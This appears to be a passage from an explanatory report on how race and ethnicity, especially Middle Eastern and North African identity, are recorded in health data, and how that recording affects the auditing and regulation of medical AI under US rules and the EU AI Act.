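The most detailed American disclosure rule is HTI-1, which the federal office for health-record software issued in 2024. It requires makers of certified software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including whether a tool uses race, how well its training data represent different groups, and how its developers checked it for fairness.

HTI-1 uses the definition of race in USCDI, a federal data list that still follows the 1997 standard, which counts Lebanese and Iranian people as White. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that 70 percent of a model's training patients were White without mentioning that some were Lebanese or Iranian. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping these disclosures to reduce the burden on developers, so a hospital that builds its own checks around them might lose the information those checks need.

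The Food and Drug Administration mostly relies on guidance, which companies can decline to follow. Its 2016 guidance on clinical trials recommended using OMB's 1997 race and ethnicity questions. A January 2025 draft on AI devices recommends that makers describe the race and ethnicity of the patients in their data and report how the device performs for different groups. Leaving out a race breakdown therefore doesn't by itself break a rule, which may help explain why so few approved devices have one.

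The EU AI Act's written requirements go further. Tsalidis and colleagues summarize Article 10 as requiring that the data behind high-risk AI systems be as representative, complete and free of errors as possible, and that developers account for where the data came from and how they were collected. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, also lets developers use data on ethnic origin to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

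These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Commission's original proposal set the later date for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 10 doesn't mention OMB's categories, and using them would be a poor way to meet its requirements. A developer has to show that the data represent the people the system will be used on. In France, many patients have North African origins, and an American file in the 1997 categories would count them as White.

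### Proposals for better records

The law leaves most of this to hospitals and developers, so the quality of the data depends largely on what they do voluntarily. Tsalidis and colleagues want hospitals to adopt quality controls and developers to publish a warranty.

Quality controls would start with patients recording their own race and ethnicity, ideally before the visit. Staff would use a script, explain why the hospital is asking, and follow up on blanks. If a patient is uneasy telling a clerk, a doctor or nurse could ask instead. Online forms could suggest categories as the patient types, which makes a long list easier to use. The hospital would compare its list of categories with census data every year.

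These steps would reduce guesses and blanks, but they wouldn't help the Lebanese patient if she filled in the form herself and the software stored her answer as White.

#### The data warranty

The warranty is a short statement on the label of a medical AI product. In the version that Tsalidis and colleagues prefer, the developer names the source of the race data and describes how it was collected. A developer who doesn't know would have to say so and add that it "cannot warranty the quality" of the data. Developers who combine several files would describe each one and disclose any statistically estimated race codes.

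The National Inpatient Sample shows the limits of this idea. It doesn't identify hospitals or states, so a developer can't find out whether a particular code came from a patient or a clerk. Every model trained on it would carry the second statement, which would be accurate but wouldn't help a hospital choose between two such models.

Tsalidis and colleagues expect many developers to start with the second statement. They hope that models with well-documented data will then be valued more highly, which would give developers a reason to demand better records. This could work if hospitals read the labels and care about them, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

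Even the preferred version of the warranty can miss an important error. A developer could correctly state that patients reported their own race on a registration form, even though the form had no Middle Eastern or North African box and a state agency later merged its categories. The warranty would be more useful if it also listed the categories patients could choose from and every later conversion of the data.

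#### Keeping the original answer and its history

A hospital could also store the patient's own answer alongside the category it reports. If the record contains both "Lebanese" and "White", an analyst can later move the patient to MENA without having to estimate. US Core's required text field can already hold the answer, so the hard part is getting every system that receives the record to keep that answer.

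Each entry could also record which standard the form followed, when the patient answered, and whether the answer came from the patient, a relative, another file or a clerk's judgment. The date matters partly because people's answers change. Hudson and colleagues add that events such as deportation threats can lead people to answer differently, and an undated entry can't be linked to such an event.

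The table shows how each proposal would deal with four ways in which the Lebanese patient could end up as White:

| What went wrong | Better collection | Warranty | Original answer | Standard, date and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk guessed from her appearance | Prevents it | Warns users, if the developer knows | No help | Marks the code as a guess |
| The form had no MENA box and no write-in space | No help until the form changes | Warns users, if it lists the categories | No help | Shows that White may include MENA patients |
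| She answered "Lebanese" and a database merged it | No help | Warns users, if it lists conversions | Fixes it | Shows which standard the form followed |
| She last answered before the form changed | Fixes it once staff ask again | Warns users, if it gives dates | Fixes it, if she wrote "Lebanese" | Separates old answers from new ones |

Recording how each code was obtained would be particularly useful in an audit. Suppose a hospital has 300 positive cases coded as MENA. Patients supplied 120 of the codes, and clerks guessed the other 180. As in earlier examples, 45 percent of the patients whose codes were guessed are really White, and the model catches 75 percent of MENA cases and 90 percent of White ones. An auditor who can't tell the two kinds of code apart will measure a sensitivity of 79 percent for the MENA group. Using only the self-reported codes gives the correct 75 percent, but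 the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to about 8.

With so few cases, random error offsets part of the gain in accuracy. The patients who answered for themselves may also differ from the rest, for example because they were less ill on arrival. Still, the auditor can publish both figures, and a large difference between them would be a warning that the guessed codes may be unreliable.

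#### Documentation for a whole dataset

STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in 2024 after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. The project recommends that people who compile datasets describe which groups the data include, how people were categorized and who is likely to be missing. It also recommends that developers check how these limits affect their models.

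This approach also works for old files, to which nobody can add new fields. However, the documentation describes only the file as a whole, so a developer could learn from it that clerks guessed a third of the race codes, but not which patients' codes they guessed.

### What collection programs have achieved

The best evidence that asking patients directly improves the data comes from the New York City healthcare system whose records were mostly blank. In *Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data in observational databases* (2019), Polubriaginof and colleagues compared those records with patients' answers on paper surveys. Of the patients who filled in their own answers, 86 percent gave usable information, about twice the share with usable information in the records.

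Some of the difference may come from who responded. People who return a survey are probably more willing than others to answer questions, so a hospital that handed the same form to everyone should expect a lower figure. Staff would also have to give the form to patients who arrive unconscious or don't read English.

Kader, Ðoàn and colleagues (2023), in *IDEAL*, describe a larger effort at NYU Langone Health, also in New York. The team held 13 online focus groups with 81 people. Participants often found it hard to fit their identity into one category. They wanted a single question on race and ethnicity that allowed several answers, a list short enough to read, and an explanation of why the hospital was asking. OMB adopted much the same format a year later.

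The health system's Epic software couldn't hide options such as "Lebanese" or "Egyptian" until someone chose MENA, so the form had to show every option at once. The team had started with 67 groups, based on the most common ancestries in the city. It cut the list to 39, which fit on one screen and included a MENA category. Each detailed group falls under one of OMB's categories, so the health system can still report in the federal format.

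The new list went live on March 9, 2023. The program shows that a large American health system can collect detailed categories, including MENA, without waiting for the federal government. Kader and colleagues wrote that it was too early to judge what had worked, and they reported no results on whether the new data are more complete or accurate.

### Costs and objections

#### Staff time

If asking properly takes one extra minute per patient, a health system with 100,000 patients needs about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten months of one full-time clerk's work. A large system can afford that, but it must also pay for training and software changes. Tsalidis and colleagues know of no public training program that a hospital could simply adopt. They want training for everyone who handles the data, including the IT staff who link files, but they acknowledge that it would compete with other priorities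 and suggest starting with a small pilot. Hospitals would also benefit unevenly, since one with few MENA patients could pay the full cost and still be unable to test a model for them.

#### Unease and fear of misuse

As noted earlier, *Patients' Attitudes Toward Health Care Providers Collecting Information About Their Race and Ethnicity* (Baker, Cameron and colleagues, 2005) found that 28 percent of people were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race. About 80 percent agreed that hospitals should collect this information, but 58 percent worried that someone could use it to discriminate against patients.

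Commenters on the HHS rule wanted a guarantee that nobody would use the data for immigration enforcement, policing or redlining (denying services to particular neighborhoods). A hospital can explain how it plans to use the data, but it can't promise that a court or a future government won't demand it. Patients who fear these uses, including some in MENA communities, can refuse to answer.

#### Privacy in small groups

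Detailed categories also make patients easier to identify. Suppose a hospital shares a file of 100,000 patients without names, of whom 40 are Yemeni and 60,000 are White. If the file also gives sex and ten age bands, each category splits into 20 groups, with an average of two people per group for Yemeni patients and 3,000 for White patients. A neighbor who knows that a Yemeni man in his seventies was treated there could plausibly find his record and read his diagnoses.

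Published tables usually leave out small counts to protect patients' privacy. The Medicare agency, for example, doesn't allow users of its data to publish counts from 1 to 10. But this also hides the groups that the detailed categories were supposed to reveal. A hospital can reduce this conflict between privacy and detail by storing the detailed answers, sharing only the merged categories widely, and letting approved researchers work with the detailed answers on the hospital's own computers.

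#### Recording something else

Some critics would prefer hospitals to record ancestry, language or social conditions instead of race, and each is better for some purposes. A hospital that needs to book an Arabic interpreter should ask about language, since many MENA patients speak only English and many others speak Persian or Hebrew.

Hudson and colleagues make a good case for adding information about where patients live. They cite a study in which zip codes with a Black majority had 67 percent higher odds of a shortage of primary care doctors, while those with an Asian or Latino majority were less likely to have one. In another, White patients with diabetes were less likely to have their yearly eye exam in areas where a larger share of residents were Black. A model given only these patients' race would miss a problem that affected everyone in the area.

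Hudson and colleagues want hospitals to record place as well as race. If a model works poorly for Lebanese patients in a neighborhood with good clinics, an audit that uses only addresses and clinics won't reveal it. Social information also has gaps, as the Epic Cosmos records on food insecurity showed.

Ancestry comes closer to replacing the race field, because "Lebanese" is already an answer about ancestry. But that answer doesn't show whether the patient considers herself White, so the hospital would still have to ask.
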